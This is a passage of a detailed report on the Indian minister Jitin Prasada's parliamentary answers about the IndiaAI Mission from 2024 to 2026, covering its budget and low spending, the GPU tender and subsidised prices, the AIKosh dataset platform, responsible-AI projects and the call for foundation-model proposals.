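# Jitin Prasada's statements on the IndiaAI Mission: computing power, AI models and datasets, 2024–2026

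## The minister, the mission and how parliamentary answers work

Jitin Prasada has been India's Minister of State for Electronics and Information Technology since 10 June 2024. In that post he answers many of Parliament's questions about the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that covers computing power, AI models, datasets, training and startup funding. Most of his answers are written, run to a few pages and consist largely of counts of chips, applicants, labs and projects.

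Prasada is a minister of state, or junior minister, at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). He works under Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister who has headed MeitY since July 2021 and also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministry. Prasada is also a minister of state for commerce and industry. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, three months before he arrived, and his predecessor, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, spoke for it at the time. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser published Chandrasekhar's prediction that the mission would benefit citizens and help the economy grow.

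### What the Cabinet approved

The Cabinet approved an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹103.7 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission. A crore is 10 million, and a lakh, another Indian unit that appears often in the answers, is 100,000.

The official announcement, PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, sets out seven components, which officials call pillars, but has no end date for the spending. Prasada later told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that the money covers five years, in the reply *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2024).

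| Pillar | What the Cabinet wanted from it |
|---|---|
| IndiaAI Compute Capacity | A pool of 10,000 or more GPUs, built with private companies, and a marketplace for AI services and ready-trained models |
| IndiaAI Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models, including models for particular sectors and "multimodal" ones that handle more than text |
| IndiaAI Datasets Platform | One place where startups and researchers can get non-personal data (the later AIKosh) |
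| IndiaAI Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries, state departments and other institutions put forward |
| IndiaAI FutureSkills | More AI courses, from undergraduate to PhD level, and data labs in smaller cities |
| IndiaAI Startup Financing | Easier access to funding for AI startups |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines for responsible AI |

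A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which developers train and run most large AI models. Vaishnaw told an audience in New Delhi that a GPU is a chip that quickly creates images and videos, which was its original use, according to Outlook Business' *India to Have Own GPUs in 3 to 4 Years*. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and a GPU can do many of them at once. Vaishnaw also said that India's biggest supercomputer had 650 GPUs, compared with the 14,000 that the mission had by then made available.

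Suppliers price computing time by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A startup that runs 100 GPUs for ten hours uses 1,000 GPU-hours. In March 2026 Prasada gave the subsidised rate as about ₹65 per GPU-hour, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), so the startup would pay about ₹65,000. Much of this computing time goes into foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

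The IndiaAI Independent Business Division, rather than either minister, runs the mission day to day. The Cabinet gave that work to the division, which is a unit of the Digital India Corporation, an agency under MeitY. Prasada named the division in his reply when Shashank Mani, a member of the Lok Sabha (the lower house), asked about the mission on 11 December 2024 (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2024).

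Much of India's public AI work lies outside Prasada's brief. *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, by the research group Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), reports about 80 to 100 questions on AI across the two houses in the winter session of 2024, which lasted less than four weeks. Members sent them to MeitY and to other ministries, including law, agriculture and railways. The Ministry of Education, for example, answered for three AI centres of excellence, in health, sustainable cities and agriculture, which have ₹990 crore in funding separate from the mission's.

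### Starred and unstarred questions

A starred question, which is marked with an asterisk in the printed list, gets a spoken answer in the house, and members can then ask follow-up questions. An unstarred question gets a written answer, with no follow-up questions.

Written answers are far more common than oral ones. ISTM's *Parliamentary Procedure*, a training note from a government institute for civil servants, puts the Lok Sabha's daily limits at 20 starred questions, of which ministers have time to answer "hardly four or five", and 230 unstarred ones. Members normally give 15 days' notice, and each ministry has fixed days for answering. Prasada's answers in this section are all dated Wednesday in the Lok Sabha and Friday in the Rajya Sabha.

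Lok Sabha's *Procedure regarding Questions* (2024) reprints the conditions that limit what a member can ask. A question should not ordinarily exceed 150 words, and it may not ask for an expression of opinion, raise a policy too large to deal with in an answer, or repeat in substance a question that a minister has already answered. The ban on repetition makes it hard for a member to pursue a partial answer to an unstarred question, which allows no follow-up. One way around this is to ask for the latest progress, as quite a few questions about the mission do.

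Members address every question to "the Minister of Electronics and Information Technology", which formally means Vaishnaw, but the name above the answer shows who gave it. On 7 February 2025, both Vaishnaw and Prasada answered questions from Kartikeya Sharma, a member of the Rajya Sabha. Vaishnaw answered a starred question on AI hardware in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). Prasada answered an unstarred question on AI that India can build and control itself in the ministry's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025). Vaishnaw also answered a starred question on the mission in the Lok Sabha in July 2025, as reported in Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*.

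So the cabinet minister tends to answer starred questions, which allow follow-ups, and the minister of state the written ones. This looks like a working arrangement, since under the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs' *Manual of Parliamentary Procedures in the Government of India* (2018), each ministry circulates its own list of which minister will answer which starred question, and that procedure does not bar ministers of state from answering them.

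### How officials write an answer

The manual also describes how a reply is prepared. The secretariat of the house must give the minister at least five days' notice, but in practice it sends the ministry an advance copy of the question so work can start earlier. Officials in the relevant section check that the question belongs to them, raise any factual problem with the secretariat (within 24 hours for the Lok Sabha, 48 for the Rajya Sabha), and start collecting material. Their draft goes to a joint secretary or the secretary, both senior civil servants, and then to the minister, who can still change it. In the Lok Sabha, the ministry uploads its unstarred answers just after noon, when Question Hour ends.

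Under the manual, officials should ask only for information that they lack or need to update what they already have. This largely explains how the answers read, because a section with a usable page about the mission has good reason to reuse it and change only the outdated numbers. Officials should also approach only the bodies that are in a position to know, so the GPU counts presumably start with the IndiaAI division and are passed up from there.

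If a reply would take more than 15 seconds to read aloud, officials attach a written statement, and for a starred question the minister tells the house only that the statement is on the table. Vaishnaw answered Sharma's hardware question this way, with one "spoken" line followed by several pages of text much like an unstarred reply.

The manual asks for a separate reply to each part of a question, as far as possible. In all the answers discussed here, MeitY instead groups the parts together, as "(a) to (d)", and gives a single reply. The practice is not new, and other ministries follow it too. In its *Guidelines and Procedure to be followed by Ministries/Departments* (2015), the Lok Sabha Secretariat complained that ministries club the parts of a question together and that the specific reply to each part "is sometimes lost".

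Mani asked whether the government had allocated funds to the mission, whether it had earmarked any for computing, and how it would make sure that the mission was effective. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied with several pages on the mission's pillars and India's part in international AI forums. It gave no amounts in rupees, although the mission's total funding had been public since March, and mentioned no checking mechanism. Nine days later, Rajani Patil asked about the money in the Rajya Sabha, and Prasada's reply included a full table of allocations.

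K.R.N. Rajeshkumar had a similar experience in the Rajya Sabha on 2 August 2024, early in Prasada's term. He asked, among other things, whether the government was considering tax incentives for firms that invest heavily in AI research. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Adoption and Development of Artificial Intelligence under PPP Model* (2024; PPP means public-private partnership), does not mention tax in any of its nine numbered paragraphs.

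Such gaps may be deliberate. If a minister replies that a matter is under consideration, Parliament treats the phrase as an "assurance", a promise to report back. The ministry then has three months to fulfil it, and a committee in each house keeps track. The phrase comes first in the standard lists of assurances that ISTM reproduces for trainees, and the manual warns officials not to imply an assurance by accident. A drafter who leaves out tax creates no such obligation. It is not known whether anyone at MeitY reasoned this way about Rajeshkumar's question, but the incentive exists, so silence in an answer could mean no, not yet, or that nobody looked into the matter.

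The numbers that ministers do give are more reliable. Under the rules that the Lok Sabha Secretariat set out, a minister who wants to correct an error in an answer has to make a statement in the house, which is embarrassing enough to encourage some care. The figures are therefore a good guide to what MeitY reported on a given day, but they aren't an outside check, because the ministry is reporting on its own programme.

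### The same words under different questions

Prasada's reply to Rajeshkumar in August 2024 began with a plain sentence about the mission. By December, MeitY was using a stock opening, which said that the government emphasises the concept of "AI for All", in line with the Prime Minister's vision of democratising technology. The replies to Mani and Patil both began this way and had identical second paragraphs, although Mani had asked about targets and funds, and Patil about progress, private partners and the barriers that startups face in getting finance. Most of the later bullet points also match. The reply to Sharma in February 2025 used the same opening, with "Prime Minister" changed to "Hon'ble Prime Minister". On 21 March 2025, a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025) gave much the same description of the mission in response to a question about AI, blockchain and quantum computing.

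Sharma's two questions make the best test, because two ministers answered the same member on the same day. Both ministers reported 19 bidders in the GPU tender, 18,693 GPUs on offer, 900 applications to an innovation challenge, 27 planned data labs and eight responsible-AI projects. Both also cited a Stanford University ranking that puts India among the top four countries in AI, and attached the list of labs. Prasada's list keeps its December order, with Gorakhpur first, while the list in Vaishnaw's starred answer has the same 27 places in alphabetical order by state, apparently re-sorted for that answer.

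Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha in 2025 that the mission's GPUs cost users about ₹65 an hour on average, the Lokmat Times reported. Prasada repeated this rate in March 2026.

A sentence such as the one about "AI for All" in a parliamentary answer is good evidence of MeitY's position but very weak evidence of Prasada's own views, because officials write the text, the rules bar members from asking for his opinion, and his cabinet minister uses the same paragraphs. Prasada may still read and agree with the answers issued in his name, and the manual gives him the chance to change every draft. He has more freedom to express his own views in speeches and in spoken replies to follow-up questions, though even for those replies officials prepare a note based on what they expect members to ask.

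The two answers share text but differ in places. Vaishnaw gave Sharma more detail on hardware, including prices and how many chips suppliers had already installed, while Prasada added a budget table and a list of other government AI projects. Those differences follow from the questions, but another does not. Vaishnaw attributed the 18,693 GPUs to "technically qualified bidders" and explained that 10 of the 19 bidders had reached the opening of financial bids. Prasada's answer mentions 19 bidders in one sentence and "bidders" offering 18,693 GPUs in the next, so anyone who read only his answer would naturally assume that all 19 were still competing.

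## August 2024 to March 2025: the budget, the GPU tender and the price of computing time

When Prasada answered K.R.N. Rajeshkumar on 2 August 2024, the IndiaAI Mission had a target of 10,000 GPUs and no suppliers. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) promised to provide them through a public-private partnership, but gave no budget or date. By 21 March 2025, Prasada could report 14,517 GPUs on offer at an average of ₹115 per GPU-hour. Members of Parliament asked repeatedly about the Mission's funding in those months and learned how the government planned to divide it, but they had to look elsewhere to find out how little MeitY had spent.

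### How the government divided the money

Prasada first gave the breakdown on 4 December 2024, in a written reply to Sajda Ahmed, a Lok Sabha member from the Trinamool Congress. Agrawal (2024) pointed out in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* that the government had not previously given the allocation for each pillar, although the Cabinet had approved the total nine months earlier.

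| Pillar | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (foundation models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
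| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Computing, models and startup finance together get almost 82% of the budget. Datasets get less than 2%, which some outside analysts think is too little. Overheads get five times as much as Safe & Trusted AI.

The Lok Sabha therefore already had the exact figure for computing when the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied to Shashank Mani on 11 December. The reply gave the attendance at two AI summits but no sums of money.

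Rajani Patil asked the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology about the money's allocation and its "utilisation across various pillars". The table she received on 20 December showed only the allocation. She also asked for the timeline for deploying the GPUs, but was given the dates on which bidding had opened and closed.

Kartikeya Sharma received the same table on 7 February 2025, except that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had changed the heading of the money column from "Allocation" to "Total Expenditure". The sentence above the table still calls the figures an allocation, so the change was presumably a mistake. But anyone who copied only the table would conclude that the mission had spent its entire five-year budget in under a year, more than 500 times what it had actually spent.

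### What the mission actually spent

India's financial year runs from April to March. The government sets a budget estimate for each programme before the year starts, replaces it with a revised estimate partway through, and later publishes the actual spending. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) has the figures for the mission. Sharma sits on this committee, which has members from both houses.

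| ₹ crore | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's request | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget estimate | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised estimate | 173 | 800 | – |
| Actual spending | 19.24 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | – |

MeitY had spent at most ₹19.24 crore, less than 0.2% of the outlay, by the time Patil asked. By the end of December 2025, more than a third of the way through the five years, the total had reached ₹276.10 crore, or 2.7%. According to the website veda.ng, which cites a Rajya Sabha reply of 13 February 2026, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore in cash by 9 February. The two figures can both be right, because IndiaAI may not have spent all the money it had received.

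MeitY told the committee that it had used the early phase to set up institutions, consult and write guidelines, and that work had sped up in recent months. This is a fair description of 2024–25, when the GPU tender took up much of the year. It explains less about 2025–26, because the mission already had approved suppliers when that year began, yet in nine months MeitY spent only 32% of a budget that the finance ministry had already cut by more than half.

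In *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, a PRS Legislative Research briefing, Menon (2026) estimates that less than 50% of the funds have been used since the mission's launch. Even that figure is high, because Menon counts the whole revised estimate for 2025–26 as spent. In *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*, Das (2026) attributes the halved budget for 2026–27 to earlier low spending.

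Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) notes that the yearly sums look low next to the five-year total. If MeitY spends all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, it will have spent about ₹1,819 crore in three years, or 17.5% of the outlay. To spend the rest on schedule, it would then need roughly ₹4,276 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the 2026–27 budget.

In March 2025 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology urged MeitY to use the mission's money in full. A year later it asked why spending was so low. It also criticised MeitY for failing to convince the finance ministry to fund its overall budget request. That criticism doesn't fit this programme very well, because MeitY got the full ₹2,000 crore it had asked for in 2025–26 and couldn't spend it. The mission's targets also grew with no increase in the total outlay. In the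 committee's 2025 report, MeitY planned to support 2,000 BTech and 2,500 MTech students and set up 200 labs. By the 2026 report, it planned to support 8,000 BTech and 5,000 MTech students and set up 570 labs.

### The tender: from 18,693 GPUs to 14,517

The mission does not buy the GPUs in this tender. Cloud companies own them, while the mission approves the companies (officials call this "empanelment"), fixes a common price for each type of chip and pays part of the user's bill. The process ran as follows, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the committee and press reports:

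1. On 16 August 2024, two weeks after the reply to Rajeshkumar, IndiaAI published its request for bids.
2. Bidding closed on 28 November with 19 bidders, the number that Prasada gave to Mani and Patil.
3. Officials checked the bidders against the entry criteria and invited 13 of them to present to a technical committee, which passed ten.
4. On 22 January 2025 IndiaAI opened the ten companies' price bids. The lowest bid for each type of chip became its L1 rate.
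5. The lowest bidder for a type of chip won approval first. The others could supply the same chip if they agreed to match the L1 rate, and they had until 14 February to do so.

The GPU count fell because of the fifth step. The ten companies had proposed 18,693 GPUs, each at its own price. A company that had bid ₹250 an hour for a chip with an L1 rate of ₹150 had to cut its price by 40% or withdraw that chip. Agrawal reported in *10 Firms Set to Provide 14K GPUs* in February 2025 that the companies had met the L1 rates for about 14,000 GPUs. Prasada gave the exact count, 14,517, on 21 March in MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). The other 4,176 GPUs, 22% of the original number, were presumably not worth renting out at the L1 rate.

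Abhishek Singh, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology official who heads IndiaAI, gave a slightly different explanation, saying that about 15,000 of 18,000 GPUs would remain after both technical checks and the opening of price bids. But technical checks can't account for the fall from 18,693, because all of those GPUs came from companies that had already passed the checks.

In his starred answer of 7 February for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, Vaishnaw told Sharma that the bidders had already installed 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs. That figure counts GPUs in place before the companies had agreed on prices, while the similar figure of 14,517 counts GPUs on offer at the agreed prices, whether or not the supplier had them yet. Agrawal reported that suppliers already had over 10,000 of the roughly 14,000 GPUs that remained after price matching. Companies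 including Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacenters still had to buy the other 4,000 or so.

A government release of 30 May 2025, which the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser reproduced, gives the first-round total as 18,417 approved GPUs, 3,900 more than Prasada's March figure. The increase may have come from companies that matched the L1 rates late, but this is a guess.

In March, Prasada answered Kunwar Ratanjeet Pratap Narayan Singh, who had asked how the government would attract suppliers and keep the system transparent after approving them. Prasada said companies could apply every quarter, as long as they bid at or below the existing L1 rates. IndiaAI had opened the next round on 21 February and would accept bids until 30 April. On transparency, he described publicity and a pre-bid meeting for that round, both of which come before approval.

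Under the rule on new bids, prices can stay level or fall but cannot rise. This helps users while computing gets cheaper but becomes a problem for suppliers when it doesn't. By the fourth round, in 2026, bidders were worried that rising costs and short contracts would make large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*.

### What an hour of computing costs

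Prasada told Singh that the average L1 rate was ₹115 per GPU-hour and that the government would pay 40% of the cost for eligible users. At that rate, an eligible user would pay ₹69 per GPU-hour.

Suppose a startup rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days. It uses 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 GPU-hours, which cost ₹8.28 crore at the average rate. The state pays ₹3.31 crore of this and the startup pays ₹4.97 crore.

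The average covers very different chips, and a developer who wants to train a large model will usually pay more. Vaishnaw told Sharma that higher-precision GPUs averaged ₹150 an hour, which would raise the bill for the same job to ₹10.8 crore before the subsidy. MeitY's January release lists the rates chip by chip, next to what it calls market prices. These are for a single GPU rented by the hour:

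| Nvidia chip | L1 rate (₹) | After a 40% subsidy (₹) | Market price, January 2025 (₹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 50 | 30 | 221 |
| A100, 80 GB | 151 | 91 | 226 |
| H100 SXM | 170 | 102 | 480 |
| H200 SXM | 140 | 84 | 645 |

The H200 costs more than the H100 on the open market but less through the mission. An L1 rate depends on which companies bid for that chip and how much they wanted the business. Longer bookings have lower hourly rates, so a company that reserved an H100 SXM for a year would pay ₹130 an hour before the subsidy instead of ₹170.

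Vaishnaw put the average discount from market prices at 42%. This implies a market average of roughly ₹200 an hour, about three times the subsidised price of ₹69. The 42% figure deserves some caution because the release does not use a consistent market price. It lists a single H100 SXM at ₹480 an hour but a set of eight at ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 each. The same L1 rate of ₹170 per GPU is therefore listed as a 65% discount for one and an 88% discount for eight. Another bidder, Locuz, has a discount of about 11% on every chip for which it set the hourly L1 rate, which suggests that at least some "market" prices are the bidders' own list prices.

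The apparent drop in the average rate from ₹115 to the later figure of about ₹65 is probably mostly the subsidy. When the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gave the ₹65 average in July 2025, it also gave a rate of ₹92 for the H100. According to veda.ng, the L1 rate for an H100 SXM fell from ₹170 to ₹153 in the second round, in May 2025, and ₹153 less 40% is ₹92. If MeitY worked out the ₹65 in the same way, the average L1 rate had fallen from ₹115 to about ₹108, and the ministry had switched from quoting the price before the subsidy to quoting the price after it. The average price after the subsidy would then have fallen from ₹69 to ₹65. This explanation fits the H100 rate better than that of veda.ng, which compares the ₹65 with L1 rates and concludes that it fits only entry-level chips.

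A third round changed the L1 rates slightly, and IndiaAI asked earlier suppliers to match the new rates, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*.

These rates can be checked against one large contract. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam AI, a startup building a foundation model, got 4,096 H100 SXM GPUs, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project cost of ₹246.71 crore. The booking was for six months, according to press reports cited by veda.ng. The project cost works out at about ₹139 per GPU-hour, which matches the L1 rate for a six-month booking in the January release. The suppliers therefore seem to have kept to their promised prices.

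The subsidy is less clear. Outlook Business quotes an unnamed person as saying that developers of foundation models get free computing, while other users get 40% off. But ₹98.68 crore is 40% of ₹246.71 crore. Either Sarvam received further support that the article does not mention, or the 100% subsidy did not apply to this contract.

The subsidy's design also helps to explain the low spending, because the state pays a percentage of the cost of computing only when somebody uses it. If users had kept all 14,517 GPUs busy day and night for a year, a 40% subsidy at the average L1 rate would have cost about ₹585 crore. The compute allocation, spread evenly over five years, is ₹913 crore a year. On the terms Prasada described in March 2025, the mission therefore could not have spent its computing budget even with every GPU in constant use. It would have needed more GPUs, a larger subsidy or its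 own hardware, and by 2026 MeitY's targets included 3,000 government-controlled GPUs.

### Safe and Trusted AI

MeitY's secretary told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that IndiaAI's first call for responsible-AI projects covered ten themes and drew over 2,000 responses. IndiaAI chose eight projects. Prasada attached the list to four answers between December 2024 and March 2025, each time giving the project titles and institutions but no budgets, deadlines or results. MeitY's January release adds a short description of each project.

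Three of the projects deal with bias. IIT Roorkee is developing synthetic data and training methods to reduce it, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in medical images and diagnosis. IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government body, are designing a fairness certificate based on a risk assessment, a set of measurements and a test.

Two other projects concern privacy and security. A group of three institutes and the same telecoms body wants to develop attack-resistant "federated learning", in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. DIAT Pune and the company Mindgraph are building AI that analyses how people behave in crowded places and gives results that humans can interpret. Because it is meant for security, this "responsible AI" project is also a surveillance tool.

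Civic Data Labs is making ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets citizens help audit automated decisions. Only the remaining two projects focus on large generative models. IIT Jodhpur is studying "machine unlearning", the removal of particular content from a trained model with as little damage as possible to the rest. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, is working with the telecoms body on Track-LLM, which looks for gaps in how developers test products built on language models.

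On 30 January 2025, with Prasada present, Vaishnaw also announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute, a central hub with universities and companies as partners. Prasada left it out of his answers on 7 February and 21 March, although Singh had asked in March about the ethical use of AI. He did mention a second call for projects on themes including deepfake detection, watermarking and stress tests.

By July 2026 the number of projects had grown to 13. If the pillar's whole ₹20.46 crore were split equally among them, each would get about ₹1.6 crore and the institute would get nothing. At the average L1 rate, the full ₹20.46 crore would rent 1,000 GPUs for 74 days.

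## March to December 2025: the AIKosh data platform and the choice of model builders

On 21 March 2025, the day of his reply on the GPU tender, Prasada also answered a question from Milind Deora, a member of the Rajya Sabha. Deora had asked whether the government was considering an "Indian Dataset Platform" to make money from non-personal data, what data it would sell, what protection standards it would follow and how it would check the buyers.

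In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), Prasada replied that the platform already existed. It had opened on 6 March as AIKosh and gave developers non-personal data for building AI. It sold nothing, so there were no buyers to check. Data owners could set the terms of access under the National Data Sharing and Accessibility Policy of 2012. Business Standard's *Datasets on AIKosh will not be available for monetisation* (2025) reported that in April an official said neither the government nor companies could monetise the datasets. The official pointed to what the ministry had told Parliament.

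The part on data protection is weaker. Prasada described how AIKosh protects information about its users but left out the more obvious risk for a data platform, that somebody could identify people in a supposedly anonymous dataset. He also cited "the Data Protection Bill", which had been an Act since August 2023.

### How AIKosh grew

AIKosh opened with 316 datasets, most of them for building or testing translation tools for Indian languages, according to The Hindu's *Government launches data platform for Indian AI models* (2025). Two weeks later, Prasada reported over 300 datasets from more than 10 organisations in 12 sectors, and over 150 AI models from five organisations.

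Later counts come from two papers by the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) and *Democratising AI in India* (2026), and from Vaishnaw's starred answer of July 2025. The most recent count is in *Accessing AI Data*, a policy note by Sachdeva, an intern at the think tank IMPRI.

| Date | Datasets | Models | Downloads so far | Source |
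|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2025 | 300+ | 150+ | – | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| 30 May 2025 | 367 | – | – | PIB |
| July 2025 | 890+ | 208 | 13,000 | Storyboard18 |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 26,000 | Sachdeva |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | PIB |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 55,706 | Sachdeva |

The number of datasets on AIKosh grew about sixfold between July and December 2025, while downloads only doubled. The platform had roughly 15 downloads per dataset in July, fewer than five by December and about four by August 2026. These ratios slightly overstate dataset downloads because they also count downloads of models and tools.

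From the end of December to the start of August, users downloaded about 4,200 items a month from AIKosh. A single collection of Indian-language text, AI4Bharat's *Sangraha* (2024), had 7,998 downloads in one month on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models and data. The comparison is rough because the two sites may count downloads differently, but AIKosh is not yet developers' main source of Indian data.

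AIKosh also doesn't hold most of the country's public data. Prasada told Deora that it integrates datasets "from all existing data platforms". Rediff's *Karnataka Launches Tathyakosh.in To Centralise India's Public Data* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI centre backed by the Karnataka government launched a rival catalogue with over 1.5 million datasets from 458 sources. The centre said it did so because public data remained scattered across many portals. AIKosh had less than 1% as many datasets at the time. A catalogue can grow much faster than a platform that validates what it publishes, but integrating data from all existing platforms was at best an aim.

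### Getting data in and out

Four days after Prasada's answer, IndiaAI invited companies, universities and non-profits, but not individuals, to contribute datasets to AIKosh. IndiaAI's *Expressions of Interest (EOI) for AIKosh Partners for Dataset Contributions* (2025) sets out the process. An organisation registers, proves its legal status and names a representative. It uploads data that concern India and identify nobody, with a description and a licence. IndiaAI then validates and publishes the submission. It does not pay contributors, but offers them recognition and help from other users in cleaning the data.

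A developer can search the descriptions without an account but must sign in through a government login service to download anything. IndiaAI's *User manual for AIKosh* calls a signed-in developer an "explorer". Explorers can download open datasets immediately, but they must request restricted ones from the contributor, who can refuse. This is how owners exercise the control that Prasada described. Each dataset is also supposed to have an "AI readiness score" to help developers judge whether it is usable, and the platform has an online workspace for writing and testing code.

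The quality of the data is hard to judge. IndiaAI mentions quality standards, but its listed criteria for accepting a contribution are a complete description, an eligible organisation and a fit with AIKosh's aims and the law, none of which tests whether the data are accurate. Verma's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025*, another IMPRI note, reports missing labels, mismatched formats and incomplete descriptions in datasets from different ministries. According to Verma, the readiness score is based largely on a dataset's description, and not all older datasets have one. Contributors also anonymise their own data, so a careless one could expose people whose records are included.

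Some contributions are substantial. Eka Care's *Empowering Indian Healthcare AI with High-Quality Data* describes 6.8 million laboratory readings from 100,000 people in India, though the company also offers the same data on Hugging Face. IIT Bombay digitised 30 old textbooks on subjects such as astronomy and medicine, producing about 218,000 sentences and 1.5 million words, according to Digital Watch's *IIT Bombay and BharatGen lead AI push with cultural datasets*. This material is useful and would be hard to find elsewhere, but it is far smaller than Sangraha, which has about 251 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

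There is even less evidence of use. Sachdeva writes that two model builders, Sarvam AI and BharatGen, trained on AIKosh data, but doesn't say which data or how much. BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay, is one of the platform's main contributors, so it presumably had some of that data already. Sachdeva also points out that MeitY has published nothing on which products or projects resulted from the downloads.

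### Chips or data

There is a good case for spending far more on computing than on datasets, which get 1.9% of the mission's budget. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science, found that international cloud companies charged about ₹325 to ₹363 an hour for an Nvidia A100, while subsidised users in India could get a GPU for as little as ₹70 an hour. Amazon's cloud business helped fund the research, although the comparison is unfavourable to Amazon. A university lab that pays a fifth of the price can run five times as many experiments, or one it could not otherwise afford.

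By November 2025 IndiaAI had allocated 22,754 GPUs to 194 users, including 62 researchers and academic institutions, 42 government bodies and 55 startups and small companies. According to the Takshashila Institution, model builders accounted for over 85% of more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies. The institution describes the subsidies as disbursed, but the entire mission had spent only ₹276 crore by the end of December 2025, so IndiaAI must have approved most of the subsidies but not yet paid them.

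Sahdev (2026), a physicist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, argues against subsidising computing in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, a column in The Pioneer. The column builds on Bharath Reddy's budget analysis for Takshashila. Sahdev argues that computing would get cheaper even without public money, because large companies around the world are competing to lower its price. In this view, a subsidy mostly makes computing cheaper a few years sooner, and the chips are nearly worthless after about eight years.

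Sahdev argues that Indian-language data gets scarcer with time. Machine-generated text is filling the web, and models trained on it lose rare words and regional usage first. Much Indian knowledge exists only in the speech of old people and is lost if they die before anyone records them. Privacy law, which Sahdev supports, also makes large collections more expensive to assemble.

Sahdev would keep the GPU subsidies and spend any additional money on data. He wants the state to pay people for recordings in languages with no written record, to digitise court files, theses and All India Radio's tapes, and to settle who owns the data that public services generate. Bhashini, the government's translation service, reportedly handled around 2.5 billion requests in 2026, and he thinks these requests will be valuable in the long term mainly as a record of how Indians speak and write.

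His argument about data is stronger than his argument about chips. Private suppliers own most of the mission's GPUs and bear the loss when the chips age, although the government would bear it for GPUs it controls. Prices also do not always fall on schedule, and suppliers in the fourth tender round worried about rising costs. The government may also want to pay for computing now to gain a few years, since a team that waits until 2029 for cheap computing will have to compete with the models available then.

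*Task-Lens* (2026), a survey of Indian speech datasets, supports Prasada on data, finding that some languages and tasks are badly underserved. It also found that many existing datasets contain unused information that would make them suitable for more tasks, so better descriptions could fill some of the gaps without new recordings.

AIKosh, Meta and Sarvam released 12 billion tokens of synthetic data, meaning text that a machine generates or translates, in 10 Indian languages, according to AIKosh's *Large-Scale Multilingual Training Datasets for Large Language Models*. This adds text on subjects such as science and health, but it doesn't help with dialects that no model has learned. Sahdev also expects this kind of text to crowd out unusual words.

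Sahdev worries that when a budget shrinks, the largest item keeps its funding and small, slow work is postponed. But the mission had plenty of unspent money in 2025–26, so MeitY could have paid for a large programme of recording and scanning without taking money from computing. The obstacle was more likely a lack of projects ready for funding. In August 2026 IndiaAI's new chief executive, Saurabh Vijay, was still saying that India needed to unlock the value of its data, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India's AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026).

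The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) proposes requiring users of subsidised GPUs to release the resulting models and datasets openly. IndiaAI chose different terms for its model builders.

### The call for proposals

IndiaAI invited proposals for Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, as *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* notes. Applicants could propose a large language model, a multimodal model or a small model for one field. Abhishek Singh, the head of IndiaAI, said in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* that they could also start from an existing open-source model if they convinced the experts.

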